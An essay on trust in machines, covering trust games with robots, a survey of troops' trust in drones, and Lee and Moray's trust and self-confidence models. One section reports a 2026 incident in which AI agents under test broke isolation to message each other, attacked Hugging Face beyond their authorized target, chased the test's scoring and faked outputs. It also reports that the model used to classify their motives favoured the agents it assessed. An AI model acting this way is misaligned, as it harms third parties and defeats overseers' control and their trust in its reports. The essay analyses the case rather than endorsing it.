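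Knowing an agent's values is not enough for trust, though. A soldier may predict an enemy commander accurately because she knows his values, and still not trust him. To trust the weapon, she would need to know that its values, or whatever it has in their place, favour her. This is Baier's condition, except that Baier asked for good will towards the trustor, whereas a weapon could be disposed to protect the soldier without caring about her.

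### Trust games with machines

If betrayal requires a motive, people should mind less when a machine fails them and be more willing to take a chance on one. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this idea by putting machines into trust games.

In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) had people play the trust game of Berg and her colleagues as investors, the players who move first. The second player, or trustee, was either a person, a robot that benefited nobody, or a robot whose earnings went to another person, who made no decisions. The researchers programmed the robots to copy choices that human trustees had made in similar games, so robots and people were about equally likely to return money.

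The most informative comparison is between a human trustee and the robot that played on someone's behalf. In both cases, a second person gains from whatever the investor does not get back, so the only difference is who makes the choice. Bohnet and Zeckhauser made the same comparison with a lottery in place of the robot, and their participants wanted much better odds from the person than from the lottery. Schniter and colleagues found that investors sent similar amounts to humans and robots, although they should have sent more to the robot if the same aversion had affected their choices.

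The players' feelings did differ with the kind of partner, but only the ones the researchers classed as social emotions, which were anger, gratitude, guilt and pride. The players also rated their contentment and frustration after the game, and these non-social emotions did not vary with the partner. This roughly matches Baier's distinction. People can be frustrated by a bad result whatever caused it, but anger and gratitude are responses to how someone has treated them.

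Betrayal aversion may still affect what people do. Dunning and colleagues argued that people trust strangers partly to avoid insulting them. This norm would raise the amounts sent to humans but not to robots, and it could offset an equally strong dread of betrayal. The robots also replayed human decisions, so investors in every version could learn how trustworthy other people were. Schniter and colleagues predicted equal investments for this reason.

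Results from other games are similar. In a game used by Wu et al. (2016), players entrusted coins to a partner and decided separately whether to cooperate. They cooperated with robots and humans at a similar rate but grew to trust the robots more completely. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* reports an online trust game with 1,077 Americans, in which calling the opponent a robot or an AI made no difference to how much they trusted it. The opponents were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to fear betrayal. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and found that people generally behave more rationally and respond less emotionally and socially towards machines than towards other people.

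Betrayal aversion therefore probably weakens when the partner is a machine, but the evidence is indirect because the trust games measured how much people sent, not the probability of a good outcome they required. A proper test would repeat Bohnet and Zeckhauser's third game with a program making the second player's choice. If people dread a hostile motive, the required probability should fall from 0.54, the figure for a person, towards 0.32, the figure for a lottery. If they mainly dislike handing over control to something that decides, it should stay near 0.54.

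### Goals that nobody wrote down

Engineers write the rules that a conventional autopilot follows, but they train an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps on its own) rather than writing out its goals. They train it largely by rewarding good results, which may leave it with aims that nobody chose. In that case, Lee and See's question about purpose has two answers: what the designers wanted and what the system pursues.

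In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and told them to solve each one by a specified method. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had not asked for the attack, so one of the investigators' tasks was to find out why the agents had joined it.

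Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and used an AI model to sort the reasons in their transcripts. For 97 agents, the model found an interest in how the test was scored; for 89, an interest in solutions or records of other attempts; and for 21, a wish to help other agents. When it had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for around 60 and the solutions or records for around 30. The researchers add that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

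The agents' interest in scoring makes sense only because they misunderstood how it worked. Many of the exercises could not be solved by the specified method. The agents had already found another way to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check which method they had used. OpenAI had included no such check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted their answers and passed. The investigators therefore needed both a goal and a false belief to explain what the agents did, as they would have for a person.

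The evidence for these motives has serious gaps. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They did not have time to check in detail how the motives had been sorted. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that sorted them, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its judgements often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained outputs that the agents had faked, although the known fakes were small and obvious.

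One way to read the case is that we now can't be sure of machines' motives, just as we can't be sure of people's. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. They may have favoured their fellow agents, or they may have treated the others' requests as instructions. A researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have carried over a habit. The transcripts fit all three explanations. The difference matters because an agent that follows instructions should stop when its operator tells it to, while one that favours its fellow agents might not.

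The other reading is that talk of motive is only shorthand for prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's move is to ask which move it would want to make, and this works whether or not the computer wants anything. On this view, "the agents wanted to know how the test was scored" summarizes what they did and what they would have done in slightly different circumstances.

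Much of the research on such behaviour can proceed on this basis. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured how 12 features of a situation, six of them strategic, affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models. *Why did my model do that?* tested explanations by changing one detail and checking whether the behaviour changed. The researchers traced one case of deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to a drive to stay consistent with its own earlier record, which was partly artificial. They acknowledge that they often have no ground truth for checking such explanations.

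The second reading assumes less, but the problem remains just as large. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know what it will do in untested circumstances, and different accounts of its motives predict different behavior there. Under either reading, she accepts a risk of harm from an agent whose future actions she cannot fully check. This is trust in the sense of accepted vulnerability, even if the agent is incapable of good will.

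Baier's point about discretion fits these agents better than her remarks on good will. She observed that people who trust someone usually leave them some discretion, and that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. Unlike a thermostat, which has no discretion, the agents had a great deal, and their writing suggests that they knowingly exceeded it. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which left out Hugging Face. From a person, this would be an admission of bad faith. Such awareness was also a poor predictor of restraint among the agents. One that recognised the activity as malicious refused to take part, but most of those that raised ethical doubts went ahead anyway.

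## What did Macdonald and Schneider find about troops and drones?

A drone has a remote crew, so a controller who calls one in depends on people as well as on a machine. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed American JTACs and JFOs about whether they would rather have a drone or an aircraft with a pilot on board overhead, and why. Most preferred a pilot on board, especially when the enemy was close to their own troops. Macdonald and Schneider argued that the capabilities of the aircraft did not fully explain this preference, and that a lack of trust in drones also contributed.

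Schneider and Macdonald (2016), in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, described the survey and used part of it to discuss which crewed aircraft the troops liked best. They gave the main finding in a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones". They answered their first critics in February 2018 and published the academic article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in *Security Studies* in 2019. The survey figures below all come from the essays, not the article, which was not yet out when the critics wrote.

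The article opens with the question of how people on the battlefield react to a new technology. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on AI and nuclear weapons, cites it under an earlier title, *The Role of Risk in Battlefield Force Employment Decisions*, which describes the survey more closely. The researchers varied the risks in a scenario and asked respondents which aircraft they would choose. They wanted to know whether capabilities alone drove the choice and, if not, what else did.

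In a later paper, *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and two colleagues (2023) cite the article to support a prediction that members of the public will more readily support a technology's use in society than use it themselves, because using it puts them at risk.

### Who answered and what they chose

The researchers recruited at bases such as Camp Pendleton and Fort Bragg, and through veterans' groups, social media sites for JTACs and the special operations community. They reported about 500 surveys and interviews in the 2016 essay, and about 450 JTACs and JFOs from all the services in the 2018 reply. They used what they call a snowball sample, in which respondents led them to further respondents.

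Each scenario raised one or more of four risks: surface-to-air missiles that could threaten the aircrew, ground troops so near the target that the strike could injure them ("danger close"), an unusually complex mission, and a strike likely to kill civilians. Respondents chose between a crewed aircraft and a drone and could explain their choice. The survey measured willingness to rely on an aircraft rather than actual reliance, because nobody had to call in a real strike.

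The preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was near and friendly fire was likely. Almost 90% chose crewed aircraft in that case, according to the Foreign Affairs essay quoted by Anderson and colleagues. When the aircrew and the ground troops were both at high risk, 63% chose crewed aircraft, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), which takes the figure from the same essay.

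The drop from 90% to 63% is hard to reconcile with one of the reasons the troops gave. Schneider and Macdonald report that JTACs said in interviews they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning a pilot with "skin in the game" who flew low enough to be in danger too. If the pilot's danger reassured them, crewed aircraft should have been most popular when the aircrew was at high risk. Perhaps the respondents did not want to send a pilot towards missiles, or doubted that the pilot would come. One JTAC told the researchers that frightened crews stay away. The two scenarios may also have differed in other ways, so the drop does not refute the "skin in the game" explanation.

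The written explanations suggest that the troops also wanted a crew whose main job was to look after them. The survey did not ask for a favourite aircraft, but respondents named one in more than 100 answers. Of these, 48% favoured the A-10, a slow attack plane built to support ground troops, and 13% the AC-130, a gunship with the same job. The F-16 and F-15, fast jets with several roles, got 9% and 1%. One JTAC wanted an A-10 pilot "trained just for CAS" (close air support, meaning strikes near friendly troops) and said that the person in the seat mattered more than the aircraft. The F-15 also has a pilot on board, so that alone was evidently not enough. A drone crew could in principle be dedicated to looking after ground troops too.

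### Was it inexperience?

Jon Askonas, a political scientist, and Colby Howard, who had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a JTAC in Iraq, thought most respondents did not know drones well. Before about 2010, they wrote, there were too few armed drones outside special operations for most JTACs to have worked with them, and the Marines' own aviation still had none. They said JTACs judge every aircraft by what it can do and how good its crew is, and they expected the doubts to fade with practice.

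Macdonald and Schneider replied with more of their data. On average, respondents had done 20% of their strike controls with drones. Neither having served in Afghanistan or Iraq nor having directed an armed drone in combat was associated with a significant difference in preferences. Respondents with an above-average share of drone controls chose drones slightly more often, but the difference had a p-value of .308. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time.

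They also looked at personal contact. Before a strike, controllers had met the crew face to face 12% of the time for crewed aircraft and 6% for drones. They had spoken with the crew by phone or video 30% of the time for crewed aircraft and 13% for drones. Among controllers with more than average contact with drone crews, the share who preferred drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. That difference was closer to statistical significance but did not reach it (p = .1146).

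These results don't show that experience is irrelevant. If 150 of the 450 respondents had above-average experience and about 10% of all respondents preferred drones, the two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. The survey could easily have missed a real effect of three or four points. Controllers who like drones may also ask for them more often, so a link between experience and preference would not show that experience caused the preference. The researchers also could not analyze special operations controllers separately, although this group had the most experience with drones, because for security reasons they had not asked who belonged to those units.

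Macdonald and Schneider were closer to Askonas and Howard on this question than their tone suggests. They read the small increases as a sign that practice and contact could build trust, which is roughly what Askonas and Howard predicted. The two sides disagreed about how much of the reluctance would remain once controllers had practice.

### The combat record

Anderson and colleagues compared the survey with what controllers did in battle. At Sirte, in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were danger close, some of them within 25 metres of friendly troops. A strike at that range needs the ground commander's explicit permission. At Manbij, in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's air strikes. Both battles took place in 2016, after the survey closed, but they closely resemble the scenario in which almost 90% of respondents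 preferred a crewed aircraft.

So controllers did not refuse to have drones fire near their own side, but it is less clear that they preferred drones in general. The drone's Hellfire missile has a small warhead. Anderson and colleagues explain that the smallest guided bombs fighters usually carried would have caught the friendly troops in the blast. A controller could trust the fighter's crew more and still call the drone because its missile would not harm her patrol.

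The totals are harder to interpret. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region covering the Middle East and Afghanistan but made only about 7% of its strikes there in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Crewed aircraft therefore made five to seven times as many strikes per sortie. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), a research group at Bard College, estimated that drones released about 13% of the weapons Air Force aircraft used over Syria and Afghanistan in those two years. In British operations over Iraq and Syria, Reapers struck on about 16% of their missions and crewed jets on more than 40%.

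These figures don't prove distrust of drones. Drones spend many of their flights on surveillance, and Anderson and colleagues report that drones played some part, often by finding the target, in just over 81% of Air Force strikes. To infer preferences from such records, a researcher would have to count only the occasions when a controller had both kinds of aircraft overhead, each with a suitable weapon.

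Drone strikes increased, and their share of all strikes did not fall as more fighter jets arrived, which suggests that controllers were not using drones only because nothing better was available. But the fighting had also moved into cities, where a small missile and a long stay overhead are most useful. The trend is therefore also consistent with controllers preferring a jet when both aircraft suit the job equally well.

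Askonas and Howard knew of one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had fired on American troops, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They grant that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. If drones had released 13% of the weapons throughout both wars and been as safe as crewed aircraft, they would have caused about three of every 25 incidents. The one documented case is below that rate, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance, and drones were scarcer in the earlier years of both wars. The record doesn't support the fear that drones are more prone to friendly fire, but it is only modest evidence that they are less prone to it.

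### Who was asked, and about what

JFOs can pass on information about a target but are not certified to direct the strike. Anderson and colleagues thought that including them was like letting unlicensed cyclists answer a survey meant for motorcyclists. Their objection is sound if the survey is meant to show which aircraft controllers will call, but weaker if it is meant to show how troops feel about a strike close to them, because JFOs face the same danger as JTACs. Separate results for the two groups would show whether including JFOs matters.

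They also criticised the use of snowball sampling, which tends to gather people who know each other and think alike. About half of Marine JTACs are aircrew from crewed planes, who might well favour crewed aircraft. The significance tests also assume a random sample, which this was not. Anderson and colleagues asked for at least a logistic regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once on a choice between two options.

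These faults make the figure of almost 90% a poor guide to what all JTACs thought. They matter less for the finding that preferences changed between scenarios, since a sample that leans towards crewed aircraft should lean that way in every scenario. Macdonald and Schneider wrote their reply two months before these criticisms appeared, so it does not address them, though in it they call the results a "snapshot" of a snowball sample at one time.

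The most damaging objection to treating the findings as evidence about trust in machines is that a Reaper has a human pilot. Whether the aircraft is a drone or a fighter, the JTAC radios a person who uses it to do what she asks. Anderson and colleagues saw no reason to call one a human team and the other a human-machine team. They added that every armed drone the respondents could have known was a version of one design, the Predator, so respondents might have generalized from it much as someone who has seen only grapes might conclude that fruit is small and grows on vines.

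The respondents mostly knew that drones had pilots, and according to the Foreign Affairs essay some knew the pilots personally. Their doubts were therefore at least partly about the pilots, who were far away and whom they rarely met. Some respondents pictured them as coffee-drinking gamers. The findings are good evidence about trust between people who work together at a distance, but they provide little evidence about trust in autonomous weapons, which have no pilots.

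Macdonald and Schneider responded to the criticism that the troops were mistaken about drones by saying that they had studied perceptions and had not tried to establish whether these were correct. Anderson and colleagues took this as an admission that the study could not explain anything. That seems unfair, because researchers can find out why people hold a belief without establishing whether it is true. For example, an airline might learn that its passengers fear turbulence because they think it breaks wings. That belief would explain their fear even though turbulence very rarely breaks wings.

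Macdonald and Schneider's reply defends their finding better than their advice. Their Foreign Affairs essay urged policymakers to reconsider their apparent commitment to an uncrewed future, but the case for doing so depends a good deal on whether the troops were right. If drones were as safe and effective as crewed aircraft, it would make more sense to train more controllers with them, as Askonas and Howard proposed, than to put more pilots at risk. The researchers denied ever wanting pilots to risk their lives merely to inspire confidence, and in the reply they turned to milder measures such as better communications, basing drone crews nearer the front and more joint exercises.

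*A Stable Nuclear Future?* calls the evidence from this survey contested. It defines a "trust gap" as people not trusting a machine to do human work even though the machine does it better. Identifying such a gap requires knowing how well the machine performs, which the survey deliberately left unspecified. The survey could therefore show a preference for crewed aircraft, but not that the preference was a trust gap.

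### Trust as a name for the result

The researchers use "trust" to mean willingness to use a drone, so a lack of trust cannot explain the survey's main result, that troops would not choose drones. Saying that troops avoided drones because they did not trust them would only mean that they were unwilling to use drones because they were unwilling to use them.

In their 2018 reply, Macdonald and Schneider also made a claim that is not circular. They had hoped to find the point at which confidence in a drone becomes high enough to create trust, but could not, perhaps because confidence was still too low. By their definitions, that point is how sure a controller must be that the drone will succeed before she is willing to use it. It is sensible to look for this point, which resembles the threshold in the earlier comparison of gains and losses. But in this claim trust is only the result, and confidence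 is the whole explanation for it.

To explain the choice of aircraft by trust without circularity, Macdonald and Schneider needed to identify trust by something other than that choice. Their later paper with Horowitz and colleagues partly does this. It uses a definition from Siegrist and others, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on a judgment that the other party has similar intentions or values. Willingness is still part of the definition, but researchers can measure the judgment separately. They can ask a controller whether she thinks the drone's crew cares as much about her patrol as she does, then see whether her answer predicts which aircraft she picks. Lushenko largely avoids the circularity because he treats trust as the result and looks for its causes in the features of the technology.

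### Could confidence explain the pattern?

If the troops thought that a drone was less likely to succeed, that belief may explain their preference for manned aircraft without trust playing any part. One reason to think so was the remote pilot's limited view. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares it to looking through a soda straw. The remote pilot has sharp video of a small area but little sense of what surrounds it, while a pilot in a cockpit takes in the battlefield faster. Anderson and colleagues also mention that since 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters received. CNAS concluded that better drones could resolve many of the troops' concerns, whereas the Foreign Affairs essay had said that they would not.

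A controller who thinks a crewed aircraft is more likely to succeed may still prefer it only when ground troops are in danger, because drones have advantages that don't depend on that danger. They can stay overhead for a long time, and they put no pilot at risk. These advantages can be enough to favor the drone when little is at stake, but a lower chance of success can outweigh them when a failure would be a disaster.

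Suppose a controller gives the crewed aircraft a 0.95 chance of success and the drone 0.90, and values the drone's other advantages at 5. The crewed aircraft's better odds are worth 0.05 × (G + L), where G is again the gain from success and L the loss from failure. If G is 20 and L is 30, the better odds are worth 2.5, less than 5, so she should choose the drone. If the enemy then moves close to her patrol, a stray missile could kill her own people, and L rises to 180. The better odds are now worth 10, so she should choose the crewed aircraft. She switches when G + L passes 100, even though her opinion of both aircraft hasn't changed.

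The same arithmetic can produce a large majority. A controller prefers the crewed aircraft when she thinks its chance of success exceeds the drone's by more than 5 / (G + L). That threshold is ten percentage points when the total stakes are 50, but only two and a half when they are 200. If nine in ten controllers thought the crewed aircraft was better by at least three points, nine in ten would choose it in the dangerous scenario, though many of them would take the drone in the safer one. Slight doubts about drones are therefore enough to produce a result close to the survey's 90%, provided that most controllers share them.

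The danger may also change each aircraft's odds of success. Drones may do nearly as well as fighters against an isolated building but worse in a confused fight at close quarters, where a drone's narrow view matters most. Controllers who believed this would turn to crewed aircraft as the enemy approached, even if drones had no other advantages.

This doesn't prove that confidence was the whole explanation. A controller who thinks both aircraft are equally likely to succeed could behave the same way if she minds a loss more when a distant crew causes it. If she gives both a 0.90 chance of success and counts a loss caused by the distant crew as 50% worse, choosing the drone adds 0.10 × 0.5 × L to her expected loss, which she weighs against the drone's fixed advantage of 5.

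| What separates the two aircraft | Case for the crewed aircraft when L = 30 | Case for the crewed aircraft when L = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: success chances of 0.95 and 0.90 | 2.5, so she chooses the drone | 10, so she chooses the crewed aircraft |
| Trust: equal chances, but a loss through the drone's crew counts half as much again | 1.5, so she chooses the drone | 9, so she chooses the crewed aircraft |

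The two controllers make the same choices for different reasons. Researchers cannot tell them apart with a survey that records only which aircraft people prefer at each level of danger, even if the sample is large and well drawn.

The interviews offer some evidence for trust. When the researchers asked JTACs whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot on board, they chose the single crewed plane. Both options were A-10s, so the gun and the armour can't explain the choice. Askonas and Howard objected that the question played on affection for the A-10, and that a cavalryman in 1913 might also have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. A bigger problem is that the ten remote pilots would presumably still have the soda-straw view. Ten aircraft can carry more weapons than one, but if JTACs fear that a pilot will mistake friend for enemy, having ten pilots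 who see poorly would not reassure them.

"Skin in the game" is ambiguous in the same way. A JTAC who wants the pilot to be in danger may think that a frightened pilot concentrates harder and is less likely to miss, which is a belief about the odds. Or she may want someone who shares her fate, whatever the odds. Proof that drone crews hit just as accurately would remove the first reason but not the second.

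### A survey that could tell them apart

A better survey would tell respondents that the drone and the crewed aircraft carry the same weapon, arrive at the same time and have the same record of hits and friendly fire in this kind of fight. Only the location of the crew would differ. The researchers would then raise the danger to the ground troops and see whether preferences changed. If only confidence matters, respondents should not favour the crewed aircraft at any level of danger, and they should always choose the drone if it keeps its other advantages. If many still prefer the crewed aircraft, and more do so as the danger grows, something besides confidence must be affecting their choice.

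Participants might not believe the figures. A controller who has heard bad stories about drones may read "95%" and think "85%". The researchers should therefore ask each participant, after the scenario, how likely she thinks each aircraft is to succeed. They should also ask what she thinks the crew wants and how far it would go to protect her. If the answers about the crew predict which aircraft people choose, among those who rate the odds equally, then trust helps explain the choice.

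Researchers could also use Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method. They would ask a controller for the lowest chance of success at which she would accept each aircraft for the same mission rather than hold fire. If she required 0.90 from a crewed aircraft and 0.95 from a drone with the same weapon, the difference would measure how much more she demands of the drone, regardless of how well she thinks it actually performs. She might demand more because she fears betrayal, or because she expects more blame if a drone kills people on her own side, so researchers would need to ask about motives with this method too.

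The survey needs a third option to answer the objection about the human pilot, namely an aircraft with no crew whose flight and weapons are controlled by a program. Respondents who dislike distance should object about equally to the remote crew and the program, while those who dislike machines should object mainly to the program. Lushenko later used a design suited to this in an experiment where officers judged technologies whose features varied independently, so he could estimate each feature's effect separately.

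Anderson and colleagues asked to see the original questions and offered to put them to the JTAC weapons officers and instructors, who work across the whole community and know drones well. Surveying this group would be a hard test of the claim that troops want something from a crew besides competence, provided the survey held the odds equal and separated the JTACs' answers from the JFOs'.

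## How do trust in the machine and confidence in oneself combine?

The troops Macdonald and Schneider surveyed had to choose between two aircrews because they could not fly the mission themselves, but many people who work with automation could do the task by hand. A pilot can switch off the autopilot, and a doctor can ignore a program's diagnosis. Since the early 1990s, researchers have explained such choices with the simple rule that people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own ability to do it.

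A user deciding whether to rely on a machine compares two agents, as in the earlier case, but here she is one of them. She does not know how likely she or the machine is to succeed, so she compares her trust in the machine with her confidence in herself.

### The pasteurisation plant

Half of the rule comes from Bonnie Muir, a human factors researcher who set out in the 1980s what trust in a machine might depend on. According to Raeth and Reising's 1998 US Air Force report, _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, she expected operators to trust a machine that behaved consistently, did its job competently and met its responsibilities. In experiments she published with Neville Moray in 1996, operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, so "trust" in this research is close to confidence in the machine.

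How such trust develops is less clear. Muir and Moray found that operators started with faith in the machine and only later judged it by its dependability and predictability. But *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

John Lee, Moray's doctoral student, added self-confidence to the study of trust. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. They could leave each controller on or do its work by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant, in which operators set two pumps and a heater and tried to produce as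 much orange juice as possible without burning or having to recycle it.

In the original plant, the researchers introduced faults that made the automation deliver more or less than the operator had asked for. Raeth and Reising explain that each fault varied at random around an average error of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. During the largest fault, a pump set to 14 might deliver about 9 or 19. Operators rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10.

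Lee's first experiment showed that a fault went on affecting trust for several trials. He and Moray published an equation for this in 1992. In Raeth and Reising's restatement, trust at time t is

T(t) = 0.57T(t − 1) − 0.74[F(t) − 0.4F(t − 1)] + 0.062[P(t) − 0.21P(t − 1)]

Here F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 (or 0 if there is none), and P is the system's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Suppose the largest fault occurs but does not affect performance. If it lasts for one trial, trust falls by about 3 points, is still half a point down in the next trial, and is 0.3 down in the one after that. If it continues, trust is about 3.5 points down in the second trial and eventually settles a little over 4 points down.

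In the second experiment, Lee compared operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence with how they divided the work. The model that he and Moray published in 1994 can be written as

A(t) = φA(t − 1) + w[T(t) − S(t)] + B + e(t)

where A is the share of the work left to the automatic controller, T is trust and S is self-confidence. The term φA(t − 1) represents inertia, the tendency to carry on as before. B is the operator's individual bias for or against automation, w is the weight of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and e stands for chance events.

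This example uses invented values of φ = 0.5, w = 0.6 and B = 25, and all other quantities are percentages. An operator who has 80% trust in the automation and 60% confidence in herself settles at 74% automatic control. Then the controller develops a fault that lasts for two trials.

| Trial | Controller | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | 80 | 60 | +20 | 74% |
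| 2 | Faulty | 50 | 60 | −10 | 56% |
| 3 | Faulty | 40 | 65 | −25 | 38% |
| 4 | Repaired | 60 | 65 | −5 | 41% |
| 5 | Working | 70 | 65 | +5 | 49% |
| 6 | Working | 75 | 65 | +10 | 55% |

In trial 2, the model gives 0.5 × 74 + 0.6 × (−10) + 25 = 56. She trusts herself more than the machine but still leaves most of the work to it. In trial 5 she trusts the machine more again, yet does slightly more than half of the work by hand. Inertia delays the rule's effect in both trials, so someone who saw only those two might conclude that the rule was wrong.

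Bias can matter as much as inertia. A second operator who gave the same ratings but had a B of 35 would settle 20 percentage points higher. The biases Lee estimated in his third experiment corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that B is more than whatever the ratings fail to explain.

Lee reports that the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers, which is a good fit for human behaviour. But these figures include the contribution of individual bias, so they overstate how well the difference between trust and self-confidence alone predicts use.

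### Why people are slow to switch

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to control manually. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Switching would have taken no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain why they persisted.

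Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. Lee and Moray concluded that people are biased towards persisting with manual control. The comparison is not quite even, because operators whose automation had stopped working had no real choice, whereas those struggling with manual control could keep trying. Gao and Lee also report the opposite bias, towards automatic control, in the later experiment and in Lee and Moray's 1994 results. Every trial in the later experiment began in automatic mode, so some of that apparent preference may have been reluctance to change modes.

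Gao and Lee represent this reluctance with a threshold, which they set at 0.27, with trust and self-confidence both measured on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. In their model, an operator who is using the automation switches to manual only when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by that amount, and switches back only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by the same amount. Otherwise she stays in her current mode, so two people with the same ratings can make opposite choices if one started in automatic mode and the other in manual.

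The threshold also explains why operators seldom divided a trial between the two modes, as the operator in the worked example does. Most used either automatic or manual control throughout. For this reason an S-shaped curve describes their behaviour better than a straight line. Gao and Lee fitted one to the choices of their simulated operators:

probability of automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

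where x is trust minus self-confidence. When the two are equal, the probability is about 61%. It rises to 88% when trust is 0.3 higher and falls to 25% when trust is 0.3 lower. Beyond that range, further changes in either rating make less and less difference.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people. It accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four experimental conditions. In the condition where it fitted best, removing the threshold reduced that share from 79% to 6%. These figures show that a threshold can reproduce what the operators did, but they are weaker evidence that it would predict the behaviour of new operators, because Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit.

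Being slow to switch also limits what operators can learn. An operator controlling the plant by hand may be unable to see whether the automation has recovered, and she cannot find out how well she would do herself while the automation is in control.

### Wrong about the machine, or about oneself

The rule describes what people do, and it reliably gives good results only if their judgments are accurate. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and its user 70% of the time. If she believes she is right 85% of the time and judges the machine correctly, she will do the work herself and get ten more cases in every hundred wrong than the machine would. If she overrates both by 15 points, she will still make the better choice and hand the work over, because the two errors cancel out.

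She can go wrong even with accurate ratings if they are averages. Suppose two-thirds of the cases are routine and the rest are unusual. The machine gets 95% of the routine cases right but only 50% of the unusual ones, which makes 80% overall, while she gets 70% of both kinds right. Following the rule, she would hand over everything. If she kept the unusual cases for herself, she and the machine together would get nearly 87% right, but she would have to judge her trust in the machine separately for each kind of case. People can make such distinctions to some extent. Lee and See report that a fault in one of the plant's controllers did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

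There is good evidence that people misjudge their own ability when they compare themselves with a machine. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though its performance was modelled on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

In 2023, He and colleagues tested the consequences of such overconfidence by having 249 people solve logic problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the advice too little. This disuse came from a mistaken view of themselves, and not necessarily from a low opinion of the machine. Showing such users a better record of the machine's successes might therefore do little good.

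People can also underrate themselves because of the machine's mistakes. In 2022 Chong and colleagues had people solve chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI. Whether participants accepted a suggestion depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. They also often blamed themselves for errors that a poor AI had caused, and kept relying on it.

The rule shows why blaming oneself for an AI's mistake is damaging. Suppose a user rates both the AI and herself at 60, and the AI then gives her bad advice. If she blames the AI and lowers its rating to 50, its rating minus hers becomes −10 and she will rely on it less. If she blames herself and lowers her own rating to 50, the difference becomes +10 and she will rely on it more, which exposes her to more bad advice.

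Danger could also affect both trust in the machine and self-confidence. For their model of a pilot in combat, Raeth and Reising assumed that self-confidence falls as danger rises, which makes the simulated pilot hand more work to the automation. They did not test this on pilots. They also cite a 1994 study by Victor Riley, which found that people may rely less on unreliable automation when errors would have serious consequences. The troops in the drone survey also turned away from the less familiar technology when the danger to them grew. Nobody can use the rule to predict what a frightened operator will do without knowing whether danger lowers trust or self-confidence more.

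### Which belief matters more?

The 1994 model gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, so a ten-point rise in one should exactly offset a ten-point rise in the other. Raeth and Reising doubted that this would always hold and suggested separate weights. Chong's results seem to support them, with self-confidence as the stronger influence, but a more recent experiment suggests the opposite.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three kinds of task: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Participants could accept an AI's answer or act on their own. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy for each kind of task. Participants' decisions to delegate depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was.

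In the paper, the researchers describe the effect of self-confidence inconsistently. They write in the abstract that self-confidence reduced reliance when beliefs about the AI were held constant, but in the introduction that it did not predict delegation after controlling for those beliefs. In both accounts, self-confidence mattered less than beliefs about the AI.

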